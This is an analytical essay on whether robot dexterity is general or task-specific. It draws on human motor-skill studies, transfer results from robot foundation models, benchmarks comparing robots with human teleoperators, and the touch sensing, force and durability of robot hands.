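Studies of people suggest that dexterity is not a single ability. In the middle of the twentieth century, psychologists and physical educators looked for evidence that people who were good at one kind of handwork were also good at others, and mostly didn't find it.

Franklin Henry, a physical education researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in the 1950s that motor skills are highly specific. Under his specificity hypothesis, people's performance on one movement is a poor predictor of their performance on another unless the two are almost identical. He found, for example, that how quickly people start a movement is nearly unrelated to how quickly they carry it out. Even tests that seem to measure the same ability can be weakly correlated. When John Drowatzky and Fay Zuccato gave people six balance tests in 1967, the highest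 correlation between any two was 0.31, which means that differences on one test accounted for about a tenth of the differences on the other.

In the 1950s the psychologist Edwin Fleishman gave large batteries of movement tests to US Air Force trainees. He applied factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well and treats each group as the sign of an underlying ability. He found a modest number of abilities, including finger dexterity, manual dexterity, arm-hand steadiness and wrist-finger speed, rather than one general dexterity or an endless number of unrelated skills.

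O\*NET's list of abilities draws on this work, so it rates finger dexterity and manual dexterity separately. In the definitions that Sartor and colleagues reproduce, finger dexterity means precisely coordinated finger movements for handling very small objects, and manual dexterity means quick movements of the hand, the hand and arm together, or both hands. Ten of the 52 abilities concern the control of movement. Fleishman and Walter Hempel also found that as people practiced a complicated coordination task, general abilities explained less of the differences in their performance, and a factor specific to the task explained more. This finding is closer to Henry's view, at least for experts.

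If robots worked like people in this respect, Fleishman's list would favor the sceptics, because separate abilities could arrive on separate dates. But both men studied how people differ from one another, and a correlation can only pick up things that differ. Write the score of person $p$ on test $i$ as a general part and a part specific to the test:

$$x_{pi} = g_p + s_{pi}.$$

If the specific parts are independent and vary equally, the correlation between any two tests is

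$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(g)}{\operatorname{Var}(g)+\operatorname{Var}(s)}.$$

Suppose that everyone earns 90 points on every test from the hands, eyes and reflexes that healthy people share, plus up to ten points from skill specific to that test. The shared part doesn't vary between people, so it produces no correlation between tests. A factor analysis would find no general ability, even though at least 90 percent of every score came from something shared. Sartor and colleagues' ranking misses shared ability in the same way. Robots lack most of those 90 points, and the advance in question would supply them.

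A high correlation would not prove much either. People who are healthy, alert and used to being tested may do well on every test without relying on a single mechanism. The studies also compare people, who have nearly the same body, whereas robots differ in their joints, sensors, strength and training data.

Binder notes that people whose fingertips have been numbed grip harder and fumble fast movements, which suggests that many kinds of handling use touch. But they can still pick up a full glass without spilling it, so losing touch does not impair every kind of handling at once.

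What people can learn is also better evidence than how they rank. Most healthy adults could probably learn any one of the six jobs in the table with the same hands and brain, which supports the view that one general system could cover them all. But people learn these trades separately, and a fully trained line worker who moved to a chip plant would have to learn the pumps from scratch. Researchers can study the question directly in machines by training one robot model on some tasks and then testing it on tasks it wasn't trained on.

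## Whether robot skills carry over from one task to another

Roboticists call it transfer when a robot succeeds at something that was absent from its training. A robot trained to fold shirts in a laboratory might also fold a towel (a new object) or a shirt in a stranger's bedroom (a new place). Its software might work in a different arm (a new body), or the robot might be able to wrap insulation around a pipe (a new task). Success at any one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. Thousands of different jobs keep AI's hardware running, so transfer to new tasks matters most here, but it is also the kind with the least evidence.

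### From camera image to movement

Most current robot models descend from RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Understanding AI, Lee's newsletter, explains how Google built it. Google started with PaLM-E, a language model it had already trained to interpret images as well as text. To get examples of movement, it had workers teleoperate 13 robots in three test kitchens over 17 months. The robots picked up objects, opened drawers and put things into them more than 130,000 times. Google wrote each movement as a string of numbers, so that a network built to produce words could produce motion in the same way.

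To run the robot, the software sent RT-2 a camera image and a question, such as what action would move a Coke can to Taylor Swift. RT-2 returned numbers that set the gripper's position, its angle and how far it should open. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took another picture, and the cycle repeated. A simple job could take dozens of rounds.

The robot carried the can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, although the robot recordings contained nothing about her. Karol Hausman, who worked on RT-2 and later co-founded Physical Intelligence, remembers this as the moment it became clear that knowledge from the internet could guide a robot. But only the choice of photograph was new. The operators had repeatedly demonstrated picking something up and putting it down elsewhere. So RT-2's success shows that knowledge about the world can transfer, but not that manual skills can.

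RT-2 was also clumsy, partly because it was slow. A robot ideally needs fresh instructions about 50 times a second, and the smallest version of RT-2 managed about five. Newer models reduce the wait by producing up to 50 movements at once, often with a technique called flow matching. In the form that Lin, Shailesh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Vision–Action Shortcut*, use, training blends a recorded sequence of movements, $A$, with random noise, $\varepsilon$:

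$$A_\tau = (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon + \tau A, \qquad v = A - \varepsilon.$$

The number τ runs from zero (pure noise) to one (the real movement). The network receives the blend of the two along with the image and the instruction, and learns to predict $v$, the change that leads from the noise to the movement. To move a robot, the software starts with fresh noise and applies the predicted change in small steps until it has a usable movement.

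After this broad training, developers usually fine-tune the model by training it further on demonstrations of one job, often on the robot that will do it. The amount of fine-tuning a new job needs is a good practical measure of how well skills carry over.

### New objects and new places

Robots can already cope with unfamiliar objects and rooms in some jobs. RT-2 could handle objects it had never encountered, in new kitchens and on cluttered counters. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, reports that Physical Intelligence's models can fold laundry and tidy up in homes absent from their training data. The review treats these two jobs as exceptions because companies have barely tested transfer in the other household jobs it covers, such as cooking and cleaning a kitchen. Even for laundry and tidying, it lists unfamiliar appliance controls and dried-on food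 as unsolved problems.

Small changes can also cause failures. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) notes that robot models are usually more sensitive to the camera's viewpoint and the starting positions of the robot and the objects than to lighting or background. This is a problem for field work because a factory can bolt the camera in place, but a robot that drives to a substation or climbs a pole has a new view of every job.

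Lin and colleagues think one cause is that models learn shortcuts. Suppose a red mug was on the table in every demonstration where the operator reached left. A model could learn to reach left whenever it detects the mug, which would fail once somebody moved the mug. To prevent this, they first train the part of the model that produces movements without any images, giving it only the instruction, the robot's state and the position where the arm should end up. They then add images through a narrow channel and train that channel to recover the same end position, so it has to keep the information that matters for the movement.

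In real-world tests with unfamiliar camera positions, lighting and clutter, this raised success rates by 13 to 17 percentage points across three tasks. In simulation, it improved four models of different designs by four to 11 points. The training argument depends on improvements like this one, which are not specific to any one job.

### The same skill in a different body

Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model has produced the most striking result on transferring skills to a different robot body. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, it folded T-shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms 80 percent of the time, although the company had collected no folding data on that robot. Experienced operators did about as well on their first attempts to fold shirts with the same arms by remote control.

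The company reported this figure itself, and robotics tests are often small. If it made 20 attempts, for example, 16 successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 58 to 92 percent. Even 58 percent would be impressive for a robot with no folding data of its own.

Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini Robotics 1.5 could use motions learned on one robot to control another, without a specialized version of the model for each. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2*, developers can adapt the 2026 model to any two-armed robot in a few hours, which implies that some adaptation is still necessary.

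According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), two robots can record the same movement as completely different numbers because their joints differ and they measure position from different points. Adding more of this data can then make a model worse. The team writes every robot's movements into one template and blanks out the parts a given robot lacks. It measures motion relative to the camera, so that movements that look alike have similar numbers. The model also uses the robot's recent movements to infer what kind of body it is controlling. With these changes, the team reports that the model transfers to robots of different shapes without further training.

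If skills transfer easily between robot bodies, a company that taught one robot to splice cable could install the skill in whatever machine could best reach the cable. This would shorten the delays for jobs that need unusual robots. But the evidence so far comes mainly from robot arms, including arms on humanoids. Nobody has shown that a skill learned at a table still works on a machine that hangs from a utility pole while its weight shifts.

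### New tasks

Claims about new tasks are harder to check, because "new" has no clear definition. Physical Intelligence's main example is loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The company found only two episodes in its training data in which a robot closed an air fryer, plus some recordings in the public DROID dataset of a different arm using one. π0.7 failed without help but succeeded when a person gave it instructions one step at a time.

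The Decoder found that in the DROID recording, the arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to the supposedly new task. Physical Intelligence calls the episodes quite different, but concedes that it can hardly establish which tasks are truly new with such a large and varied dataset. Researchers have had the same argument about language models for years, because a model that seems to solve a problem may have been trained on a near copy of it.

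For AI's dependence on people, whether robots can recombine steps they know matters more than whether the air fryer counts as new. Almost no job in the supply chain consists entirely of new steps. A robot could learn most of the steps in a vacuum pump repair, such as loosening bolts, on other machines. If recombination worked well, the number of essential jobs would matter much less than the number of basic steps, and a model that had learned nearly all the steps could become useful for many jobs at about the same time. This is the strongest argument for a shared cause, and the air fryer example gives it modest support.

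Physical Intelligence can use the coached sessions to train a planner that gives the instructions itself, so the company doesn't have to teleoperate the robot through the task. A general AI that had read the pump's manual might do the coaching instead of a person. The intelligence argument depends on something like this, but the robot would still need to be able to do the basic steps.

### Fine-tuning for each job

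Broad training helps with individual jobs. Rivière and Denain describe a Toyota Research Institute test that compared specialist models, each trained on a single task, with a model that was trained broadly and then fine-tuned. Across 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones, the general model matched or beat the specialists on nearly every task. Physical Intelligence says a single π0.7 model equals its earlier specialists at folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes.

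These results show that one training process can support many skills, but not that robots can do each job without additional work specific to it. Rivière and Denain found that for the hardest tasks they reviewed, companies still fine-tune their models on examples of the task, and that the results are not yet reliable enough for wide commercial use.

The product that Physical Intelligence launched in October 2026 is built on the assumption that robot skills carry over from one task to another. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) invites companies to upload their own data, fine-tune the latest model and run it on their robots from the cloud. The early applications vary widely. One customer's wheel loader scoops material into a dump truck at a commercial site in Utah with nobody in the cab. Another's two-armed robot smooths the edges of spacers used in its own construction,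 with a model the customer fine-tuned over four days.

The company found that the obstacles differed from job to job. One robot struggled with an inside-out garment, another with an ingredient that would not stay in the scoop, and a third with a part that landed in the wrong position. But developers followed much the same process each time, collecting demonstrations, training and testing the model, and using the failures to decide what to record next. Both sides of the dispute could cite these findings, because the obstacles are specific, as Lee would expect, while the method for removing them is general and each new version of the model gives every customer a better starting point.

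If robots take on jobs one at a time, how long the process takes depends on how much training each job needs. In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published his "Humanoid Olympic Games", a set of everyday challenges designed to be hard for robots. Physical Intelligence took up the challenge, and Rivière and Denain report that it collected under nine hours of task-specific data for most of the tasks. One task was unlocking a door with a key, which Holson called "a crazy hard precision skill", especially without any sense of force. The robot did it, but took about five times as long as a person. Holson has since published a harder set of challenges.

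At nine hours each, 10,000 jobs would take 90,000 hours of demonstrations, which 45 operators could record in a year. By this measure, fine-tuning every essential job separately would take little labor and would not prevent a sharp threshold. But nine hours of demonstrations didn't make the robots very reliable. They succeeded about 52 percent of the time on average, and the demonstrations of using a key involved one lockbox and one door, with no test on other locks. Operators would also need access to the equipment, which is much harder to arrange for a working chip machine than for a lock. Physical Intelligence writes that construction, surgery and warehouse automation each require an entire company, which suggests that most of the delay would come from work other than recording demonstrations.

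### Robots compared with people

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) presents the Physical AI Leaderboard, a public test of how close the best models come to human performance on a simple job. It began with one task, moving wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. A Franka arm with a two-finger gripper does the picking. For comparison, a person operates the same arm by remote control, so hardware differences don't affect the comparison.

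The test records how long each successful placement takes and counts an item the robot drops and never recovers as taking infinitely long, so a single curve can show both speed and reliability. Even after fine-tuning for the test, the best of four publicly available models took about seven times as long per item as the person operating the robot. The top two models performed too similarly to rank.

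A robot that is seven times slower than an operator can make up part of the difference by working longer hours. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can work 20 hours a day. That is two and a half times an eight-hour shift, so roughly three robots would match one operator.

Failures are harder to make up for by adding more robots. According to a press report from late 2026, people operating the arm reached 94.7 percent reliability on the leaderboard, while the best model reached 71.2 percent. These figures may cover more than bin picking, since Arkhangelskiy planned to add insertion and small-part assembly. The best model failed about five times as often as a person using the same hardware, so better hands alone would not close the gap. This supports Cotra's suspicion that software is holding robots back, at least on tasks this simple.

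In PhAIL, Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 recent papers and found that they typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition and that none reported a margin of error. He estimates that detecting a five-point difference between two models by counting successes takes 600 to 1,500 paired trials per object. One model in his test ranked third on one sensible measure and first on another. Small differences between published success rates are therefore almost no evidence that one model is better than another.

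### Whether better models lift every task

If success on different tasks had a shared cause, a model would succeed at fairly similar rates on similar tasks, and a better model would do better on all of them.

Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives Google's own figures for the July 2026 model, running on the humanoid robot Apollo:

| Task | Robot hand | Success |
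|---|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | SharpaWave | 92% |
| Tying a trash bag | SharpaWave | 44% |
| Ziplock bag task | SharpaWave | 40% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | SharpaWave | 36% |
| Dustpan task | SharpaWave | 32% |
| Picking up from a shelf | Inspire | 76.3% |
| Picking up from a table | Inspire | 68.4% |
| Picking up from the floor | Inspire | 45.7% |

Tasks that look similar to a person may differ greatly in difficulty for a robot. The robot succeeds 92 percent of the time at unscrewing a bulb but 36 percent of the time at screwing it in, though both tasks use the same hand, the same bulb and nearly the same motion. The likely reason is that screwing the bulb in starts with a small extra step, lining up the threads.

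But all five SharpaWave figures are multiples of four, which is what 25 attempts per task would produce. With so few attempts, the differences among the four tasks that scored 32 to 44 percent could be due to chance. The results could therefore be read as one easy task and four hard ones of about equal difficulty. The four hard tasks involve different objects, and their similar scores are at least compatible with the robot lacking one skill that all four require.

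Tasks with very different success rates can also still reach the same standard at around the same time. The robot succeeds 11.5 times per failure at unscrewing a bulb and 0.47 times per failure at the dustpan task, a 24-fold difference, or between four and five doublings. If the number of successes per failure doubles at the same pace for every task, the dustpan task will reach any given standard, such as 99 percent success, between four and five doublings after the bulb. That lag is more than four years if a doubling takes a year, but about nine months if it takes two months.

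Google's next model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, followed in November 2026 and gives a rough idea of the pace. According to kv.by's *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Google tested it on 200 tasks and found success rates 30 to 100 percent higher than before, depending on the task. If the dustpan task improved by that much, its success rate rose from 32 percent to between 42 and 64 percent in about four months. At that pace, it would lag behind the bulb task by roughly ten months to two and a half years. This estimate is very crude, since Google has not said that the dustpan task improved and the two tasks may not progress equally fast.

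The reported range suggests broad improvement, as the training argument implies. But it must exclude tasks on which the older model already succeeded more than 77 percent of the time, because a 30 percent increase would push their success rates past 100 percent. The gains also varied widely, from 30 to 100 percent. If the hardest tasks improved least, the gap between easy and hard tasks would widen even as the average rose.

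UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that Apollo robots running the new model reached 96 percent success in Mercedes-Benz factories. UA.News says the robots assembled components, but kv.by's more detailed account says they sorted parts into trays for the assembly line, which is much easier. Kanishka Rao of Google DeepMind said that removing the remaining 4 percent of failures would be difficult. Carolina Parada, who leads its robotics work, said that developers have to choose between maximum accuracy in particular situations and breadth across many tasks. If that trade-off persists, companies will keep tuning separate versions for jobs where failure is expensive, and those jobs will be ready at different times.

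Tests of general AI models also bear on this question, and directly on the intelligence argument. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had nine language models control a simulated humanoid by writing code, while separate software kept it balanced. Laurente-Ticong describes the results on ten household and industrial tasks in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. Newer models did far better on average. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0, while Anthropic's Claude Fable rose from 29.1 in version 5.1 to 57.5 in version 5.2.

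The models did well on some tasks and made almost no progress on others. All nine earned full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, and GPT-6.2 Astra also earned full marks on tasks with a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor belt. No model got a single item of laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models placed a total of five dishes in the rack. They failed because they had trouble grasping objects. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, the robot had pressed it between its palms without closing its fingers.

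This is a small version of the straggler problem. General intelligence raised the average quickly, but the tasks that required a grip stayed near zero. The robot was simulated, and simulators model contact poorly, so part of the failure may come from the test. Laurente-Ticong also describes a Robocurve experiment with physical arms that had to stand three bottles upright. Better control software around the same AI model raised the success rate from five in ten to ten in ten and cut the median time from 16.6 minutes to four. A person could do the task in a few seconds, but the improvement shows that a weak result can come from the software around a model.

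Anthropic found a similar pattern in its own tests. When language models controlled a robot arm through low-level commands, newer models were better at reaching for objects and grasping them, but they completed the whole task at most 5.5 percent of the time. They did better when they could use pretrained robot models for the movements. These results suggest that skill at desk work has so far carried over to planning a physical task much more than to handling the objects. They don't refute Binder's argument, since no current system can do every remote job.

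Progress is uneven across a wider set of jobs. Rivière and Denain rate robots that pick warehouse items of varying weight and fragility as ready for production, and estimate from interviews with roboticists that these robots succeed more than 99 percent of the time. They rate connecting the cables inside a desktop computer as severely limited even in the laboratory, because nobody has shown a robot working in a space that tight. They rate assembling unfamiliar IKEA furniture lower still, at the early research stage. Cabling is the closest of these jobs to data-center work. The battery maker CATL claims 99 percent reliability for humanoids that plug flexible cables into battery packs, where the ports are easy to reach, so the tightness of the space seems to matter more than the type of plug.

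### Data and computing power

Robot models could improve evenly across tasks but still do so slowly, and the limit seems to be data. Epoch AI has estimated that robot manipulation models are trained with only about 1 percent of the computing power used to train the largest AI models. Companies could therefore train much larger robot models on existing chips if they had enough suitable data.

The Qwen Team tried to get as far as possible with public data alone. Its training set of about 38,100 hours adds less to the scarce public recordings than its size suggests. The team made 24,800 of those hours, or about two-thirds, from 1,933 hours of video of people, which it rendered repeatedly with different robots in place of the human hands. Only about 11,400 hours come from robot datasets, and at least 3,600 of those are simulated.

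The conversion treats a hand as a gripper. Software tracks the fingers in each video and places the gripper midway between the thumb and a blend of the index and middle fingertips. The distance between the thumb and that blend sets how wide the gripper opens. The software then erases the person's arm from the picture and draws in a robot arm. It does this for 15 robots, each of which has to stand where it can reach all the same points.

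This method multiplies scarce data and teaches a model that the same motion can look different on different bodies, but it cannot add information missing from the original video. Reducing hand motion to a pinch also discards much of what fingers do, such as rolling a nut onto a bolt or holding one part while turning another. The jobs in AI's supply chain that need fine finger control would therefore gain the least from such data.

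The recordings also cover a narrow range of robots and settings. About 92 percent of the robot hours come from one-armed or two-armed robots working at a table. Only 868 hours involve mobile robots or humanoids, all of them at tables or elsewhere indoors. The Qwen Team argues that generalization in earlier models is "largely superficial", because researchers tested them with small visual changes and kept the robot, the type of task and the layout the same. On the usual benchmarks, models with no large-scale robot training match or beat models that have it. The team therefore built harder tests and reports that its model clearly outperforms π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, on them.

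Real-world scores from other laboratories remain modest. *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark* (Xinhua, 2026) reported in January that the leading model on RoboChallenge, a test of 30 everyday tasks on physical robots, succeeded 50.33 percent of the time, and that no other model had passed 50 percent. The Qwen Team has since claimed first place in the benchmark's generalist track, with a relative improvement of 20 percent.

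The spare computing power makes a sudden jump easier to imagine. If somebody found a cheap way to record varied physical work, including the forces involved, developers could scale up their models a hundredfold without waiting for new chip plants. A hundredfold increase in data is between six and seven doublings, so if the steady gain per doubling in *EgoScale* held, robots could improve several times in quick succession. But the data would have to cover line repair and pump maintenance as well as kitchen and tabletop tasks, and almost nobody is recording people doing that repair and maintenance work.

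## Robot hands, touch and durability

More training data will not help a robot whose hands are too weak or too fragile for the job. Cotra suspects that software holds robots back, and the bin-picking test on the Physical AI Leaderboard supports her, since a person operating the same arm did far better than any model. Some designers of robot hands disagree. In *ORCA*, Christoph, Eberlein and colleagues (2025) describe a hand they built at ETH Zurich and say that the bottleneck in dexterity lies "arguably even more in hardware" than in software.

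### Why Brooks expects humanoids to stay clumsy

Rodney Brooks led a humanoid robot project at MIT in the 1990s and later founded Rethink Robotics, which sold thousands of factory robots. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors' money, so he is not a neutral observer. Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) starts from the humanoid makers' plan to sell a machine that can take over any manual job without changes to the workplace. Such a machine has to handle objects as well as a person does.

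Tesla and Figure hoped to reach that standard by training on video of people using their hands, copying a method that had already worked for speech recognition, image labeling and language. Brooks argues that it worked in those fields because engineers gave the networks the right signal. Before training a speech system, for example, engineers usually cut the raw sound into short frames and split it into frequency bands, using techniques that grew out of research on how much of a voice a telephone line had to carry for the listener to understand it. People had also long used cameras and writing to share images and language with others who could understand them, so those recordings were known to contain what mattered.

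No technology can yet record what a hand feels, store it and replay it to somebody else. Brooks considers this a fatal gap because human dexterity depends heavily on touch. The hairless skin of a hand contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some detect gentle indentation, which reveals shape and texture, and others detect the tiny vibrations an object makes as it starts to slip. Sensors in the muscles and tendons also detect how hard the arm is pushing.

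Video doesn't record these forces, and recordings of joint angles capture little of them, because a finger barely moves when it presses harder on a rigid object.

Brooks illustrates the importance of touch with two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, the researchers have anesthetized her fingertips, and she takes four times as long, though she still has feeling in the rest of her hand and knows how to light a match. She fumbles with the box, can't pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and struggles to turn one the right way around.

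Brooks also thinks companies are teaching robots the wrong thing. Their models learn which movement to make given the current sensor readings, while people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He concludes that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

The match videos show that losing touch makes a task harder for someone who learned it with touch. One of Brooks's readers objected that a machine might learn the same task from other signals. Brooks replied that he did not object to other sensors and was arguing only that ordinary video would not be enough. His claim is much narrower than his title suggests, and developers have since moved partly in the direction he recommended. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) describes a study in which 10,000 hours of glove recordings produced better results than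 two million hours of web video, after identical later training. This fits Brooks's view that the kind of data matters more than the amount. But gloves also track finger positions more accurately than web video does, so touch may not be the reason for the better results.

Robots may need far fewer than 17,000 sensors. Pei reports that researchers cut one hand's sensors from 92 to 21 and kept 93 percent of its performance. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) describes a hand that rotated objects without a camera, using 16 sensors that registered only contact or no contact. But turning an object in the palm is a narrow skill, and Pei finds that touch data from one hand are hard to reuse on another because their sensors differ so much. There is still no common format for recording touch, which was Brooks's original complaint.

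### What people do without fingers or feeling

Binder accepts that no robot hand matches a human one, but doesn't think that matters much for industrial production. Some people who have lost an arm farm, weld and do construction work with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers worked by a cable and essentially no sense of touch. People with permanently numb fingertips learn to guide their hands by eye, and some people born without arms fly planes or paint with their feet or mouths. Binder also notes that most everyday tasks are still possible in mittens, though slow and clumsy.

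A reader made a similar point to Brooks, citing a woman who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity was far from what factory work or nursing requires. He added that people without arms also live full lives but can't do factory work unless somebody restructures the jobs.

Brooks and Binder can both be right, because they measure robots against different goals. Brooks tests the humanoid makers' promise that workplaces won't have to change, while Binder assumes that AI systems would rearrange the work to suit their machines. AI self-sufficiency is closer to Binder's goal, since slow and clumsy repairs can be good enough. The prosthesis users' success is weaker evidence about robot bodies than it looks, because the users have a human shoulder and trunk, feel the pull of the cable through the harness, and in most cases have a second hand.

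A machine can also do without a hand if the tool is fixed to its arm. Automatic screwdriving stations detect a crossed thread from how the resistance changes as the screw turns. Other machines wrap tape at a set tension or join wires with ultrasonic welding. According to Binder, a person usually still feeds these machines and positions the work, but simple grippers can already do that kind of coarse handling. This approach works wherever the job can be brought to the machine, so it suits factory work much better than work in a manhole.

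### Why nobody hires cheap remote operators

Teleoperation tests robot bodies more directly because a human brain replaces the weak software. For decades, people have remotely operated mechanical arms in places too dangerous to enter. More recently, students built a two-armed robot from about $30,000 of parts, and an operator used it to vacuum, make coffee, empty a dishwasher and make a bed. Binder cites a Wall Street Journal test in which an operator wearing a headset controlled the humanoid NEO as it loaded a dishwasher, fetched a bottle from the fridge and folded laundry. He notes that he has not seen humanoids do anything heavy or forceful, such as digging or using power tools.

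Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders argued in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* that AI would almost certainly not be doing nearly all human work at human cost by that year. In a discussion of the essay, one of them pointed out that plenty of intelligent people would gladly control robots for a dollar an hour, yet companies don't hire them. He concluded from this that current robots could not do most human jobs even with human-level AI in charge, partly because human bodies repair themselves and last for decades. His opponent replied that better AI could make up for worse robot bodies.

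Binder answers that teleoperation is clumsy, so it shows only the minimum that a robot's body can do. Operators usually can't feel what the robot touches, and they have to judge depth and contact from a screen or headset. Pei describes a user study in which people who controlled a robot hand through camera tracking failed every time they tried to wipe a whiteboard or type. An interface called DexDirect collected 17 times as many successful demonstrations as one rival system and three times as many as another. Differences that large suggest that the controls often limit performance before the hand does. Binder adds that companies had little reason to build stronger general-purpose robots while no software could use them.

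This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. Suppose an operator earning a dollar an hour works through the robot at a tenth of normal speed. Work that would normally take an hour then costs $10 in wages, well below the $30 that Binder assumed for a factory worker. The operation could therefore still be profitable if clumsy controls were the only problem. But the job would also take ten hours of robot time, with ten hours of wear, supervision and repairs. The lack of a large remote-labor industry is therefore some evidence that the whole system is still too slow or too unreliable, though it doesn't show whether the hands are to blame.

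### Three kinds of work, three kinds of hardware

Binder is least confident about tasks that involve soft materials, work done by feel, or strong force in awkward positions. Each kind of task needs different hardware. He thinks these tasks are a minority of installation, maintenance and repair work, which makes up about 6 percent of the labor in his model economy.

Better AI would help a robot predict how soft materials such as the loose wires of a harness will move, but the robot also has to catch them. A person's fingers close as soon as they feel a wire. To do the same, a robot needs fingertip sensors whose signals reach the motors quickly. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, notes that touch readings in current hands update more slowly than the joint controls. The sensors could be simple, since detecting contact is enough to trigger a grasp. A stiff power cable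 also requires an arm strong enough to bend it.

Work done by feel is much more demanding. A technician reaching for a connector behind a flange or a fastener deep inside a cabinet has to recognize its shape, find its edge and feel whether it is sliding sideways. *MIDAS Hand* (2026) explains that touch supplies information about contact and force when something blocks the view. The MIDAS design has 283 sensing points, each measuring force in three directions. A finger also has to be thin enough to fit the gap, which leaves less room for sensors and wiring.

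Robots have one advantage here, because cameras in the palm, which Figure has used, can see into places where a person's head won't fit. But the fingers still hide the point of contact at the last moment. Binder thinks this is plausibly where automation will lag longest.

Exerting high force is mostly a problem for the rest of the body, not the hand. A person braced against something solid can push about three times as hard as one standing free. Binder suggests that a robot could clip itself to the structure or clamp onto a heavy wheeled weight. Industrial arms can already lift up to 2,300 kilograms, and manufacturers sell sealed versions for foundries, but an arm that size can't climb a utility pole. This job still needs a light, strong arm with something to hold on to. It and the hidden connector need different advances, since more sensitive fingertips would do almost nothing for this job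 and a stronger arm would do almost nothing for the connector.

### What current hands can do

Robot hands have improved quickly. The most advanced new ones have 20 to 22 driven joints, which motors can move independently. In a study of 1,827 factory procedures, Xiaomi found that hands with 17 to 21 driven joints held objects stably 15 to 38 percent more often than hands with 6 to 15, and that the benefit shrank beyond 23. Xiaomi makes a 21-joint hand, so the result needs independent confirmation.

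The table gives makers' and designers' figures, most of them from Pei's survey. The ORCA figures come from Christoph and colleagues, and the DexLink figures come from *DexLink Hand* (2026).

| Hand | Driven joints | Force | Touch sensing | Working life | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linkerbot O6 | 6 | Over 3 kg per finger | Not given | Not given | About $930 |
| DexLink | 16 | Not given | None yet | Not given | Under $400 in parts |
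| ORCA | 17 | Not given | Contact only, at the fingertips | Over 10,000 cycles without failure | Under 2,000 Swiss francs in parts |
| Wuji Hand | 20 | About 15 newtons at the fingertip | Not given | Over 300,000 grasps | About $16,000 |
| Shadow Dexterous Hand | 20 | Not given | Optional | Not given | Over $100,000 |
| Unitree Dex5-S | 22 | Not given | Pro version | Not given | About $6,500 |
| DexHand021 Pro | 22 | 50 newtons | Whole palm | Over 300,000 cycles | Not given |

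None of the seven hands has a figure in every column, so nobody can tell from these numbers which is best overall. The forces are also hard to compare. Abuelsamen found that makers quote six different measurements as fingertip force.

A newton is roughly the weight of a 100-gram object. *RAPID Hand* (2025) reports that its robot hand's index finger pressed on a force sensor with up to seven newtons, which it describes as enough for most daily objects because they weigh less than a kilogram. Seven newtons would not be enough to loosen a tight bolt by hand. Having many joints doesn't guarantee strength. One open-source hand can form all 33 grasps in a standard list, but its fingertips push with only about two newtons.

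Makers of robot hands now advertise touch. Xiaomi's hand has 1,500 sensing points, about a tenth of the number of receptors in the skin of a human hand. Sanctuary AI says its sensors can detect a force of 0.005 newtons, about the weight of half a gram. Individual sensors are therefore already very sensitive, and the harder task is to cover a whole hand with them and keep them working.

### How long a hand lasts

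Pei considers durability, rather than the number of joints, the most important limit on robot hands today. A warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, and makers rate the leading hands for 300,000 to 500,000. At that pace a hand would reach its rated life in one to two months. Pei warns that the ratings can't be used to predict how often a hand will need replacing, because the loads in the tests may not match the loads at work. *Physical AI* notes that the ratings are for unloaded motion. Companies that install robots described popular hands that failed after about 50 grasps of a five-kilogram object, and Figure reported that the forearm failed more often than any other part in its trial at BMW.

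Academic tests are gentler still. Christoph and colleagues had their robot hand grasp a plush animal every four seconds for two and a half hours, and it completed all 2,250 grasps without breaking. A longer test ran for about 20 hours. They left tests of the touch sensors for later, though Abuelsamen reports that one hand's fingertip skin and sensor wires failed after about 2,000 to 7,000 grasps. *PHD-Hand* (2026) describes about 200 hours of tests on a single prototype, but its designers have not yet studied fatigue in the elastic rods that move the fingers. Few makers publish how often their hands need repair.

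Robot hands that wear out quickly are expensive. A $16,000 hand that lasts 300,000 grasps costs about five cents per grasp, or $430 to $530 a day in a warehouse, if the owner throws it away when it fails. A human worker paid $30 an hour costs $240 for an eight-hour shift. A $6,500 hand that lasted a million grasps would cost at most $65 a day.

Easier repairs would also bring the cost down. The ORCA hand's joints pop out of place under too much force instead of breaking, and its user can tighten a slack tendon in seconds. *Ruka-v2* (2026) describes a hand that uses less than $1,500 of materials and that a laboratory can repair itself, with much less downtime than a commercial hand. These designs help most when somebody is nearby to do the repair. AI systems without people would need robots to do it, and those robots' hands would wear out too.

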